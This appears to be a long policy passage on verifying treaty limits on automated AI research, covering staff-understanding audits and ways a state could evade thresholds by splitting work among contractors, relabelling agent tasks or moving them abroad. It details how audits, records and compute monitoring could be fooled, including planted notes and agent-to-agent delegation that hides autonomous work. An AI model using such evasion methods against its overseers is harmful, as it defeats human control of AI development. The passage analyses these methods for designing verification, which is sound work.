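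The auditors study the contribution before telling the people responsible for it about the audit. They then call a meeting on notice too short for anyone to learn what they should already understand. If the meeting doesn't happen in time, the contribution goes on hold, with the same restrictions as if it had failed.

At the meeting, which might last up to ninety minutes, contributors may use AI to find and display files but not to analyse them or compose answers. They must also disclose anything they learned only after the work was done. At least one contributor must be able to adequately answer each question about design, code and process. The standard is lower for results, and nobody has to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, since no one in the industry can.

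Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented case about software that runs experiments and promotes the best model to a queue that other teams use. The team responsible for the software describes its design well. When an auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, the team leader answers that the software leaves it out of the ranking. The auditor asks to see where, and a colleague finds that the software instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so a failed run could be promoted. Nobody knows whether this has happened. The team fails the test, although people had reviewed every code change and every process metric looked healthy.

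The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for improvement, or a failure. One critical gap is enough for a failure. The laboratory must then pause the release of any system that depends on the contribution, including for internal use, until the team can show that it understands the work. After repeated failures, the whole unit temporarily loses its authority to release and must withdraw affected releases. Contributors can appeal, and a failure must not count against anyone in a performance review.

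Auditors can examine only a sample of contributions. If a fraction *p* would fail and the auditors pick *n* at random, their chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, provided the failures are independent. For *p* = 25% and *n* = 17, this is just over 99%. But Bodkin and colleagues calculate that reaching a 99% chance takes 44 audits if 10% of contributions would fail, and 90 if 5% would.

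These figures concern whether a laboratory has any failures, which is useful for an early warning, but a treaty would probably require an estimate of how many. Seventeen audits would also turn up at least one failure 83% of the time in a programme where only 10% of contributions would fail. If auditors found four failures in 17, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 50%. That is a weak basis for accusing a government of having lost human control of its research, let alone for sabotaging its datacentres.

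As of early December 2026, no frontier laboratory is known to have piloted the audits. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits, which would take two full-time auditors a total of about 1,000 hours and laboratory staff about 150. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access, but neither promise includes testing what staff understand. The pilot's designers admit that if it found no gaps, it would be unclear whether the staff understand their work or the audit can't detect when they don't.

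### Audits in a state that wants to pass them

Bodkin and colleagues designed the audits for companies that might drift into ignorance, and their replies to the main objections are good in that setting. They counter cramming with short notice, questions the contributors haven't seen, and follow-ups that expose rehearsed answers. They also rely on a blameless culture, which gives engineers little reason to cheat. A government laboratory can't offer that, because its staff would know that a failed audit could bring sabotage on the country.

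Such a laboratory could instead keep a standing group of scientists who study each important contribution as the agents finish it. If the scientists did this before accepting the work, they would pass the test honestly. This is harder to arrange than a low automation figure because it takes scarce experts, and it would improve oversight. But the agents might still be doing nearly all the research, and a rival worried about speed would want to know how long the agents had to wait for the scientists.

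Manipulating the choice of staff and the records would be an easier way to cheat. The laboratory proposes who attends, and the auditors check the names against the project's records and may call others. That check works only if the records are accurate. A state could add its best scientists to the logs of projects they barely worked on, and plant fake notes suggesting that they had understood the design at the time.

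To prevent superficial audits, Bodkin and colleagues require expert auditors with deep access to code, training materials and internal planning. That access would teach a rival's experts most of what a spy would want to know, so a government has a legitimate reason to refuse them. It might instead offer access to one well-run unit. If only 2% of that unit's contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits there would find a failure only 29% of the time, even if failures were much more common in other units.

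They concede that covert projects can escape the audits altogether. They reply that frontier research needs a lot of computing, and that laboratories' existing controls would not let a project use so much without tracking what it produced. This is persuasive about a rogue team inside a company, but a government that runs a secret project also runs the controls, and it can give a military institute its own datacentre. The institute's contributions would then never enter the pool that the auditors sample.

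## Splitting the work across contractors, subsidiaries and state laboratories

Auditors and inspectors examine the organisations that a rule covers. A government can therefore get around an automation threshold by changing which organisations its AI agents work for, without changing the agents or their work. The method depends on whether the threshold is a number of tasks or a percentage.

### Dividing under a number and under a percentage

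Suppose a treaty lets each organisation complete at most 40,000 agent tasks a week, and a research programme completes 97,000. Its managers could divide the agents equally among a company, a subsidiary and a state institute. Each would complete about 32,300 tasks, and all three would comply. If the agents' output doubled, five organisations would be enough. Companies are cheap to register, and even if the treaty lowered the limit to 10,000, the managers would need only ten organisations for the original 97,000 tasks.

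A percentage limit is harder to escape by splitting the work. If the limit is a 95% agent share and the managers divide people and agents in the same proportion, each organisation has about 32,300 agent tasks and 1,000 human ones, so its agent share is still 97%. An unequal division doesn't help either if the rule covers every organisation, because the programme's 97% is a weighted average of their shares and at least one must be 97% or higher.

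The managers therefore need to move agents somewhere the rule doesn't cover. If it covers only a list of named companies, they can put all the people in the listed company and leave 27,000 agent tasks there. The 3,000 human tasks are then a tenth of that company's work, so its measured automation is 90%. Contractors outside the list, with hardly any researchers of their own, run the other 70,000 agent tasks. An exemption for small organisations would create a similar loophole. If the treaty ignored any organisation with fewer than 10,000 agent tasks a week, eight contractors could run all 70,000 by taking 8,750 each.

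### What it costs to divide research

The contractors' agents need a model to run on, and anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it. Copying the weights is easy. A trillion weights stored at one byte each would cross a 10-gigabit line in under 14 minutes. Keeping them secret at many sites is harder. If a company and its eight contractors had one site each, and each site had an independent 5% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 37%.

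The company could instead keep the weights and sell the contractors remote access. This would avoid the extra copies, but the contractors' agents would run in the company's datacentre, and the work would be theirs only by contract. An inspector who counted tasks by where the agents ran, rather than by who ordered them, would assign all 70,000 to the company again.

Dividing research can also slow it down, because experiments build on one another. Suppose an experiment takes ten hours and needs one earlier result, which is equally likely to come from any of three organisations, including the one running the experiment. Two times in three, the result comes from another organisation. If it takes two hours to arrive, the average experiment takes 11.3 hours, or 13% longer. If a security office needs a full day to clear each transfer, the average is 26 hours. The delay per transfer therefore matters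 much more than the number of organisations.

In a 2003 study of human programmers, James Herbsleb and Audris Mockus found that software changes involving several sites took about two and a half times as long as similar changes made at one site, largely because more people were involved. AI agents that can read one another's complete records might lose less time, but the people directing them would still have to coordinate.

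Managers can limit the delay by dividing the work where few results need to pass between organizations. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* that models of research automation usually assume two kinds of ability, software engineering and the "research taste" to decide which experiments are worth trying. A split that lowers the percentage of work counted as automated follows roughly the same line, since the people stay in one organization and choose the experiments while contractors' agents do the engineering.

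A developer can move some research projects to another organization whole. Fist and colleagues describe an open problem in AI safety on which Anthropic's models achieved a 97% performance improvement, against 23% for two human researchers with a similar budget of five to seven days. A contractor could take on a project like that, which has a score and an end date, and send back the result. A large training run is much harder to separate from the developer's other work because it combines changes from many teams, and changes that work well alone may interfere with one another.

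Research is fastest if every organisation uses the same code repository, job queue and store of results. The division then exists only on paper and barely slows the work, but a spy who got into the repository would see eight supposedly independent contractors editing the same files. Actually separating the organisations leaves less evidence but slows the research, which defeats much of the purpose of automating it. The state would still have to pay the contractors and move data between sites, and both leave traces.

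### The American 50% rule

The United States has tried to stop companies from dividing themselves in this way to escape export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods. The restrictions used to exclude legally distinct subsidiaries, so a listed firm could create a new company to do its buying. If the Bureau listed that company, the firm could create another. The Bureau wrote in the Federal Register (2025) that this had forced it to add to the list frequently.

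The rule the Bureau adopted on 29 September 2025 extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed organisations together hold at least 50%. In the Bureau's example, one listed company owns 35% of an unlisted firm and another owns 15%, so the firm is restricted. Any company half owned by that firm is restricted too, although the two listed companies' combined indirect stake in it is only 25%. Exporters who know that a listed organisation has a stake but can't establish its size must generally obtain a licence before shipping, so concealing the size doesn't help the buyer.

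A company that is 49% owned by a listed company is not automatically restricted. The Bureau treats a large minority stake or shared directors only as a warning sign that calls for more checks, though it can still list such a company individually. The compliance-data company Kharon says the test concerns ownership, not control, and applies only downwards, from a listed company to the companies it owns. If a ministry owned ten institutes and the Bureau listed one, the other nine would be unaffected. Some newer export controls do depend on a company's parent. A November 2026 rule on remote access to chips depends partly on where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

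The 50% rule was in force for six weeks. The United States suspended it on 10 November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025). The suspension was due to end a year later, but days before the deadline the Bureau of Industry and Security extended it until 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). Kharon reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had cited continuing efforts to reach a broader deal with China. As of early December 2026, the gap that the rule was meant to close is open again. Exporters still can't knowingly sell to a company that acts as a front for a listed one, but they have to recognise the front themselves.

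China obtained the suspension through its bargaining power, not because of the wording. A state with similar power could keep a clause on affiliates out of an AI treaty altogether.

### Affiliates in California and New York

Two American state laws on AI use a broader test. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, impose their heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, on a frontier developer that "together with its affiliates" had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Neither law limits automation, but a treaty could borrow their definition of an affiliate as anyone who controls the developer, is under its control, or shares a controller with it. A developer with revenue of $100 million whose sister company takes in $450 million would then meet the revenue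 threshold, and the ministry's ten institutes would all be affiliates of one another.

However, both laws add up only revenue this way. The computing test for whether a company is a frontier developer refers only to the developer. New York's definition of a "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert", which might cover companies with no common owner that act together. California's definitions contain no such phrase.

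New York's wording would constrain a national government much less than it constrains a company. It defines a person as an individual, a company or "any other nongovernmental organization", which seems to leave out government laboratories. The act also exempts academic research at New York's accredited universities, and an institute funded by government grants may have little or no revenue to count. These choices make sense in a law aimed at companies, but if a treaty used the same wording, a determined government could avoid its limits by placing its agents in such institutions.

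### Cash deposits and the purpose of a split

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Someone with $27,000 can try to avoid a report by depositing $9,000 at each of three banks, much as the invented programme divides its tasks among three organisations. Splitting deposits to avoid a report is a crime under US law, called structuring. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, guidance from the council of federal bank regulators, quotes the legal definition, which covers transactions of any size, at any number of banks and over any number of days, if their purpose is to evade the reporting requirement. The definition applies to people acting alone or together, whether or not one of them owns or controls the others.

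Purpose is difficult to prove, though. The regulators warn that deposits of $9,900 on a Monday and again that Wednesday may be innocent. They suggest looking for stronger signs, such as money orders with consecutive numbers and the same handwriting. In AI research, comparable signs might be contracts signed in the same week for workloads just under the limit, or the same unusual bug in code at three supposedly unrelated institutes.

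The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found in *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017) that the IRS had mostly enforced the anti-structuring law against people whose money was legal. Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases* puts the share at 91% of 278 sampled investigations in which auditors could tell where the money came from. The New York Times had reported that the IRS seized money without filing criminal charges, leaving owners to prove their innocence, and that many gave up. In October 2014 the IRS announced that it would stop seizing legally earned money for structuring.

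A ban that depends only on purpose can apply to someone who isn't hiding any other wrongdoing. An AI treaty with such a ban might first catch an ordinary company that had set up subsidiaries for tax reasons. The tax service could return the money it had wrongly seized, but a state that sabotaged a laboratory because it misread innocent contracts would have no similar way to correct its mistake.

### Biopreparat

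The Soviet Union spread a secret biological weapons programme across nominally civilian institutes for well over a decade. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing such weapons, in 1972. Within about two years it had created Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation in the microbiological industry. Generals ran Biopreparat, which employed about 30,000 people and did much of its work for the Ministry of Defence. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), a history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, and *Biohazard* (1999), a memoir by its former first deputy director, Ken Alibek, both describe the organisation.

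Its planners divided the research by subject. An institute at Koltsovo in Siberia worked on viruses, including smallpox, and one at Obolensk, near Moscow, on bacteria such as plague. A Leningrad institute studied how to turn microbes into particles that would survive dispersal, and a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could produce anthrax in quantity. Parts of the network also did real civilian work, which managers could show visitors.

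The Convention bound the Soviet Union whichever organisation did the work, so this division gave it no legal exemption. The division did help conceal the programme, and the Convention had no inspectors to uncover it. When anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments suspected the army, but knew little about the civilian institutes until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of the Leningrad institute, defected to Britain. American and British experts visited four sites in January 1991 and saw chambers for testing aerosols, but their hosts insisted that the work was defensive. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

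Pasechnik could expose Biopreparat because he was senior enough to know what his institute's work was for. Better wording would not have exposed it any sooner. An automated AI programme would have fewer people like him. Its contractors might employ a few dozen technicians who knew only that they kept some agents running, and agents would have replaced the researchers who might once have defected.

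### Showing control or common purpose

Ownership is a poor guide to who directs a firm when a government can give orders to companies it doesn't own. Reuters reported in 2021 that a firm backed by Chinese state bodies had bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. ByteDance said the subsidiary handled only some of its platforms in China. The 1% stake would fall far short of a 50% ownership test. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the president make private companies put national defence orders ahead of other orders, without the government owning any part of those companies.

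A treaty could instead count every organisation that a state can direct, but that might cover the whole economy, and under a percentage limit the extra human work would lower the state's reading. If the invented programme's total included universities whose researchers completed another 10,000 human tasks a week, the reading would fall from 97% to 88%. A rule that combines organisations therefore has to include only those that work on the same programme, and the state being measured shouldn't choose them.

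California's campaign finance law has a more precise test. It adds together the political contributions of several organisations if one person, or a majority of the same people, directs them, even if the organisations are otherwise separate (Justia, *2019 California Code*, 2019). A research treaty could likewise add up all agent tasks that the same people direct. The listed company and its contractors would then share a single reading of 97%, whoever owned the contractors.

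Fist and colleagues propose setting thresholds for particular research activities that are likely to pose severe risks. That would avoid some disputes about an organisation's status, but someone would still have to decide which organisations' activity to add together.

To establish control, an inspector would need to show who chose the contractors' experiments and who could stop them. Company registers contain neither fact, and a state can appoint a separate committee for each contractor and give every committee the same instructions. Common purpose may be easier to show, because the results have to be combined somewhere. If eight contractors' improvements all end up in one company's next model, the contractors are working on one programme, whatever their contracts state.

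Shared unreleased weights would also be strong evidence, since laboratories guard them and have little reason to give them to strangers. A treaty could presume that organisations running the same unreleased model belong to one programme unless the state proves otherwise. The 50% rule puts a similar burden on exporters who can't establish how large a listed organisation's stake is. The state could avoid the presumption by running the contractors' agents on a model that anyone can download, if a good enough one existed.

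## Relabelling research agents as products or ordinary engineering

A state can also keep the same agents, chips and staff in place and change only how its records describe the work. Any rule on automated research has to exempt some uses of AI agents, or it would cover much of the software industry, and product development is the obvious exemption.

Suppose the managers of the invented programme classify 60,000 of its 97,000 weekly agent tasks as product work. The rule now covers 37,000 agent tasks and 3,000 human ones, so the automated share falls from 97% to 92.5%, below the 95% threshold. The programme would also fall below a limit of 40,000 agent tasks per organisation, without setting up any contractors. Some of the 60,000 tasks may really be product work.

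### Why the label is easy to change

AI companies sell the tools they use for their own research. Chan and colleagues name OpenAI's Codex, Google's AntiGravity and Anthropic's Claude Code as products that automate software engineering, which they call a key component of AI research. The same agent, running the same model, can repair a customer's website or a training script.

The tasks overlap too. When an agent fixes a bug in the software that runs a finished model, the fix helps both paying users and any research agents that depend on that software. Practice questions written for a legal product can go into the next model's training data. A coding evaluation produces a score that the sales team can advertise and researchers can use to choose between two training recipes. Epoch AI's list of more than sixty AI research tasks puts monitoring training runs and keeping a public service stable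 in the same category. By that list, an engineer who keeps a chatbot online does AI research, but Chan and colleagues might exclude the same engineer as product staff.

In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson asks how to distinguish routine AI development from recursive self-improvement. Managers of the hypothetical programme would have to answer that question for an agent task about every six seconds, day and night, and outsiders could check only a few of their answers.

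### Labels a programme could use

A laboratory could describe its internal research agents as a product under test. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports from a July 2025 workshop that AI companies often use new models internally for research before releasing them. During that period each agent is also an unreleased product, and its users' complaints help to improve it, so the description would be true. Even if a treaty exempted testing for only 90 days, the laboratory could start a new test with each new version.

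A developer could also record research as customer deployment by giving one of its own research groups a customer account. The agents' work would then appear as sales. An account full of AI experiments wouldn't look odd, because universities and start-ups also buy coding agents to do AI research.

Capability work can pass as safety work because the two are hard to separate. Treaty negotiators would have good reason to exempt safety research, since many people who want limits on automation want safety to catch up. But in 2022, for example, OpenAI researchers trained a model on people's judgements of its answers and presented this as a way to align AI with what users want. Raters preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The technique made the model both better behaved and much more useful, so a state could honestly classify such a project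 as either safety or capability work.

Whether labelling a project as safety work keeps it from counting as research depends on the definition of research. Chan and colleagues' definition includes safety and security work, so the label makes no difference there. CSET defines AI research as work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. A state could claim that a safety project falls outside that definition, but it would have to argue that the project did not make the model more capable.

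The last label is "AI-assisted". On Epoch AI's scale of automation, AI "assists" at level 2, where a human mostly drives and reviews everything, and "collaborates" at level 3, where it does large chunks under close direction. A manager can make autonomous work resemble level 3 by cutting it into steps and having someone type an instruction between them. Another method is to have agents delegate to each other. Anthropic describes agents that now hand hours of work to other agents, so one request from a person may set off hundreds of tasks. If the log includes only the request, the work will look like a person working with AI help. Unlike nominal sign-off, this doesn't require anyone to approve anything.

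### Chinese firms and the research tax break

Firms relabel on a large scale when a threshold makes it profitable. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied InnoCom, a programme that cuts the corporate tax rate to 15% for firms that spend a large enough share of their sales on research and development (R&D). The standard rate was 33% until a 2008 reform lowered it to 25%. The reform also replaced a single 5% threshold with three that depend on a firm's sales.

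Chen and colleagues looked for bunching, an unnatural cluster of firms at a threshold, in tax records for about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. Firms bunched exactly where the tax break began, with small firms only at 6%, medium firms at 4% and large firms at 3%. Large foreign-owned firms, which had low tax rates before 2008, showed no clear bunching until the reform took those rates away.

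Bunching alone doesn't prove relabelling, because a firm just short of 3% might do more research. The accounts allowed a second check because Chinese firms report R&D as part of their administrative expenses, alongside items such as office salaries and travel. If managers were moving ordinary costs into the R&D line, the other administrative expenses should fall abruptly at the threshold, and they did.

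| Annual sales (yuan) | R&D needed, as share of sales | Drop in other administrative expenses at the threshold, as share of sales | Estimated rise in reported R&D near the threshold, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 million | 6% | 1.4% | 10% |
| 50–200 million | 4% | 1.3% | 17% |
| Over 200 million | 3% | 0.8% | 25% |

Chen and colleagues then fitted a model of how large firms choose between real research and relabelling, and estimate that on average 24.2% of the R&D these firms reported was relabelled. A firm at the tenth percentile relabelled 4.3%, and one at the ninetieth relabelled 42.3%. The tax break also increased real research, by 16.4% at the median firm that responded to it. Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato, one of the four economists, told the Duke Chronicle that "[firms] are gaming the system a little bit" (*Chinese companies leverage 'research and development' for tax cuts, study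 finds*, 2018).

Some of the drop in other expenses may reflect real changes, such as a firm shifting money from offices to laboratories or recording research it used to overlook. When the economists assumed a quarter of the drop was real, their other estimates barely changed. The 24.2% figure is still a model estimate and is less certain than the bunching, which is visible in the raw data.

The tax authority held invoices from the firms' business partners, so inventing purchases was risky, and firms usually recorded real expenses under a different heading instead. The managers in the hypothetical programme would be doing the same with real tasks, and an inspector who checked that each task had taken place would find nothing wrong.

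Firms wanted a higher figure and a state would want a lower one, but a more important difference is who does the checking. Firms that applied for the tax break had to pass a special audit, and Chen and colleagues estimate that relabelling a little cost them little, but that the cost climbed steeply as the amount grew. The invented programme would have to relabel more than 41% of its agent tasks to get below 95%, which is roughly what the boldest tenth of firms managed. A determined state audits its own laboratories, so that rising cost would hardly restrain it. It would also have more to gain, because under MAIM it would be trying to avoid sabotage, and in the economists' simulations bigger tax cuts led to more relabelling.

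An inspector could not use the bunching test on AI programmes, because only a handful in the world would be near a threshold. The second check would work better. If 60,000 tasks a week moved out of the research column and the product column grew by the same number with no new product to explain it, the inspector would have reason to ask whether the state had relabelled them. The check would miss relabelling that began before anyone was counting.

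### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Soviet Union misstated the purpose of a large radar for more than six years after the United States found it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited both countries' defences against nuclear missiles. Because a large radar that warns of incoming missiles can also help direct interceptors, the treaty allowed new warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward. It allowed large radars anywhere if they tracked objects in space or helped verify treaties.

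In July 1983 an American satellite detected a ten-storey radar that had been under construction for several years near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. The radar faced north-east, across Soviet territory. Soviet officials said it was for space tracking, and the military had given it a number in the series used for space-tracking sites.

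Podvig (2002) explains in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* that the radar was in fact part of an early-warning plan that the Soviet government approved in September 1979. It was of the same family as the warning radars at Pechora and Gabala. Podvig adds that Soviet planners also intended their warning radars to track objects in space, so this one could have done the job they falsely declared as its purpose, much as a research agent could also serve customers.

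The United States judged the radar by its location, direction and capability rather than its declared purpose. In *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements*, Reagan (1987) told Congress that the radar closed the last gap in Soviet warning-radar coverage, and that the Soviets had offered no credible alternative explanation.

Soviet officials privately agreed that the radar broke the treaty. Vitaly Katayev, who worked on arms control for the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote in a December 1986 note, now published by George Washington University, that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty and that the Americans had been given the space explanation. In July 1988 the Foreign Ministry's chief arms control expert, Viktor Karpov, was still telling reporters it was for tracking "space objects", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*.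 Another Soviet paper, *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, answered the charge by pointing to a new American radar in Greenland. Soviet diplomats then proposed a second label. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze suggests making the site part of an international space centre and says that dismantling it would be a pity.

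In October 1989 Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar station was an "open violation", according to the Los Angeles Times report *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. By then Washington had made dismantling it a condition for concluding a treaty on strategic weapons.

American analysts could reject the claim that the radar was for space tracking because a radar's position and direction are visible from orbit. Satellite pictures can't expose relabelled research agents in the same way, since a datacentre looks the same from above whether its agents are answering customers or designing the next model. Even with satellite pictures, the radar dispute lasted six years, which is longer than a rival might have once a programme is fully automated.

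### Defining research by what its output feeds

A treaty could apply the American approach to agents by asking whether a task's output feeds the training of a stronger model, whatever the task's label. That test would cover a bug fix in the training code, whichever budget paid for it, but not one in a billing page. Inspectors wouldn't have to overturn every label. If they showed that 20,000 of the 60,000 relabelled tasks fed training, the count would return to 57,000 agent tasks out of 60,000, or exactly 95%.

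The word "feeds" is hard to define. A fix that lets a public chatbot run on fewer chips also frees chips for experiments. Customers' conversations may enter a training set a year after an agent built the feature that collected them. Counting only code and data that go directly into a training run would miss the evaluations used to choose the training recipe, while a loose reading would cover almost everything an AI company does.

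Judging the effect of AI on research is hard even when the company being assessed helps. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a report that Anthropic commissioned from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they would previously have done in two. It attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with writing code, "with substantial uncertainty". Before publication, Anthropic removed the evidence that METR had found most useful, because it might help competitors. That estimate covered a whole company, but a treaty would need thousands of smaller judgements, and a state could also withhold evidence on the grounds that it might help competitors.

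### Classifying computing jobs

Inspectors might try to recognise research from chip activity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses a scheme in which a datacentre operator shows that its chips' activity matches the pattern of an approved job, such as running a particular model on a particular number of chips. This might expose a training run that a state had declared as customer service, because training a model uses chips differently from running one.

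Classifying computing workloads by their usage patterns would do little to catch relabelled agents, because the patterns probably don't depend on the subject of the work. A model answering questions about sports would look very similar to the same model answering questions about cybersecurity, and an agent repairing a shop's website would look like one repairing a training script. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide their computing among activities, but note that someone still has to develop systems to classify that computing.

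Reading the agents' logs would work better than relying on labels. Epoch AI suggests sorting records of internal AI use into categories such as "writing experiment code" and "deciding what experiment to run next". A classifier that read the logs could easily tell code for a shop from a training script. But the state would supply the logs and could leave some out.

### Tracing code and data into a training run

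Inspectors could also work backwards from a finished model. A laboratory's records normally show which code and data went into a training run and where each piece came from. If agents wrote most of the training code, these records would show it even if the laboratory had booked the agents' work as product development. Chan and colleagues mention a standard for labelling AI-generated code, proposed by the coding-tool company Cursor, that would make the tracing easier.

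Inspectors would have to check that the declared code and data produced the model. Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed in 2023 that a developer hand over its data, code and copies of the model saved during training, so that a verifier could rerun selected parts of the training and compare the results. This is feasible, but it would give a rival's inspectors the developer's most valuable secrets.

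Cryptographic proofs could in principle keep those secrets while showing that a given model produced a given output, but they currently require far too much computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) roughly estimates that such proofs take 500,000 times as much computing as the work they verify. It cites an experiment in which proving one use of a fairly small model took a single chip 803 seconds. If each of the 97,000 agent tasks involved only one use of the model, the proofs would occupy about 129 such chips all week. But an agent may call its model hundreds of times in a task. At 300 calls per task, the proofs would need nearly 39,000 chips, even for a model much smaller than those at the frontier.

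Tracing also misses research that leaves nothing in the final model. Suppose agents run 200 experiments to find one improvement to the training recipe. An inspector working backwards from the model finds only the change that succeeded, so the 199 failures stay classified as product work, although the laboratory needed them to find the improvement. A researcher could also read an agent's result and type the ten lines of code by hand, so that the code traces back to a person.

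### Counting every internal agent

The simplest remedy is to count all the agents that an organisation uses internally, whatever they do. The 60,000 tasks would return to the total and the reading would go back to 97%. Inspectors would no longer argue about whether a bug fix was research.

Counting all agent work would overstate research automation at companies that use agents for ordinary software. For example, a firm might have a small AI laboratory where people still do half of the 1,000 weekly research tasks, while agents do 50,000 of the 51,000 weekly tasks on payroll systems and websites elsewhere in the firm. The combined count is 50,500 agent tasks out of 52,000, or 97.1%. By this measure the firm appears slightly more automated than the invented programme, and a rival that relied on the figure might sabotage a company whose agents mostly work on payroll systems and websites.

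The problem will grow as agents take over more programming. Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter, on average, as they did between 2021 and 2025, and the company hasn't split that figure between research and products. A treaty could limit the count to organisations that train frontier models, which would exclude banks and retailers. But the developers of frontier models also sell some of the world's most widely used software, so they would have a legitimate reason to move their product engineers into a separate company. Inspectors would then have to distinguish such splits from ones meant to hide research. An internal count would also miss agents that a laboratory had recorded as belonging to its customers.

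## Moving agent workloads to other countries

A programme can label every task correctly and still lower its reading if the threshold counts only work done inside one country. Suppose the managers of the invented programme move 50,000 of its 97,000 weekly agent tasks to datacentres abroad. Agents at home then complete 47,000 tasks and people 3,000, so the domestic reading falls from 97% to 94%, below the 95% threshold. The agents abroad run the same model and report to the same researchers.

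This works only if those researchers stay in the country. If a third of them moved abroad with the agents, their 1,000 weekly tasks would also leave the domestic total, and the reading would be 95.9%.

### What can move

Running agents is the easiest part of the work to move, because instructions and results are mostly text and code. A signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel through cable to a datacentre 5,000 kilometres away and back, which makes no difference to an agent that works for an hour. Researchers can direct the agents from their home country, and the foreign site needs only technicians.

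Data-heavy experiments are harder to move, since a petabyte takes more than nine days to cross a 10-gigabit line. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives so that their employer could train a model there on about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips. Frontier training runs are even harder to move, because they need tens of thousands of chips working together, and a site that large is hard to hide.

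The model's weights usually have to be stored where the agents run, and the programme's managers must keep them secret. The managers must also control the results and the choice of what to study next, or the agents are no longer doing the programme's research. They can protect the weights and their control of the research by owning the building, staffing it with their own people and holding the encryption keys, but each of these precautions is also evidence of who runs the site.

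### Whose threshold the agents count towards

Suppose a firm from one country runs agents in a second country, on chips owned by a company from a third. If a treaty counts work by location, the 50,000 tasks count toward the host's reading. The site employs no researchers, so its work is 100% automated and could push the host over a limit it never meant to approach. But if people elsewhere in the host country completed 2,632 AI research tasks a week, the host's reading would be just below 95%, assuming its own laboratories used no agents, and both countries would comply. A host that had not signed the treaty would not be bound by the threshold.

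Counting tasks by who owns the chips would make the third country responsible for work it can't see. It would also make the United States responsible for much of the world's research, since American cloud companies rent computing to customers almost everywhere. Counting by who directs the agents assigns the 50,000 tasks to the firm's home country, where the researchers are.

General international law supports the same conclusion, but too weakly to rely on. The articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001 attribute conduct to a state when people act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice had interpreted "control" narrowly in 1986. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but the court did not hold it responsible for their abuses because nobody had shown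 that it had effective control of the operations concerned. A government that paid for a laboratory abroad and let the managers there choose the experiments could make a similar defence, so treaty negotiators would need to write their own attribution rule.

### Computing that already crosses borders

No automation threshold is in force, so nobody has yet needed to move agents abroad to escape one. Companies move computing abroad to get chips, electricity and customers, but a state could copy their arrangements to hide research agents.

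The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the Chinese companies training their latest models in South-East Asian datacentres to use Nvidia chips. That month the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had gained access to about 2,300 advanced Nvidia chips in Jakarta. The chips belonged to Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company whose main shareholders are Qatari and Hong Kong groups. A treaty could assign these chips to any of three or four governments, depending on whether it counted them by where they are, who owns them or who directs their use.

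In May 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 would build and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate. It is part of a planned five-gigawatt campus. A treaty that counted only work on American soil would leave out every agent that OpenAI ran there.

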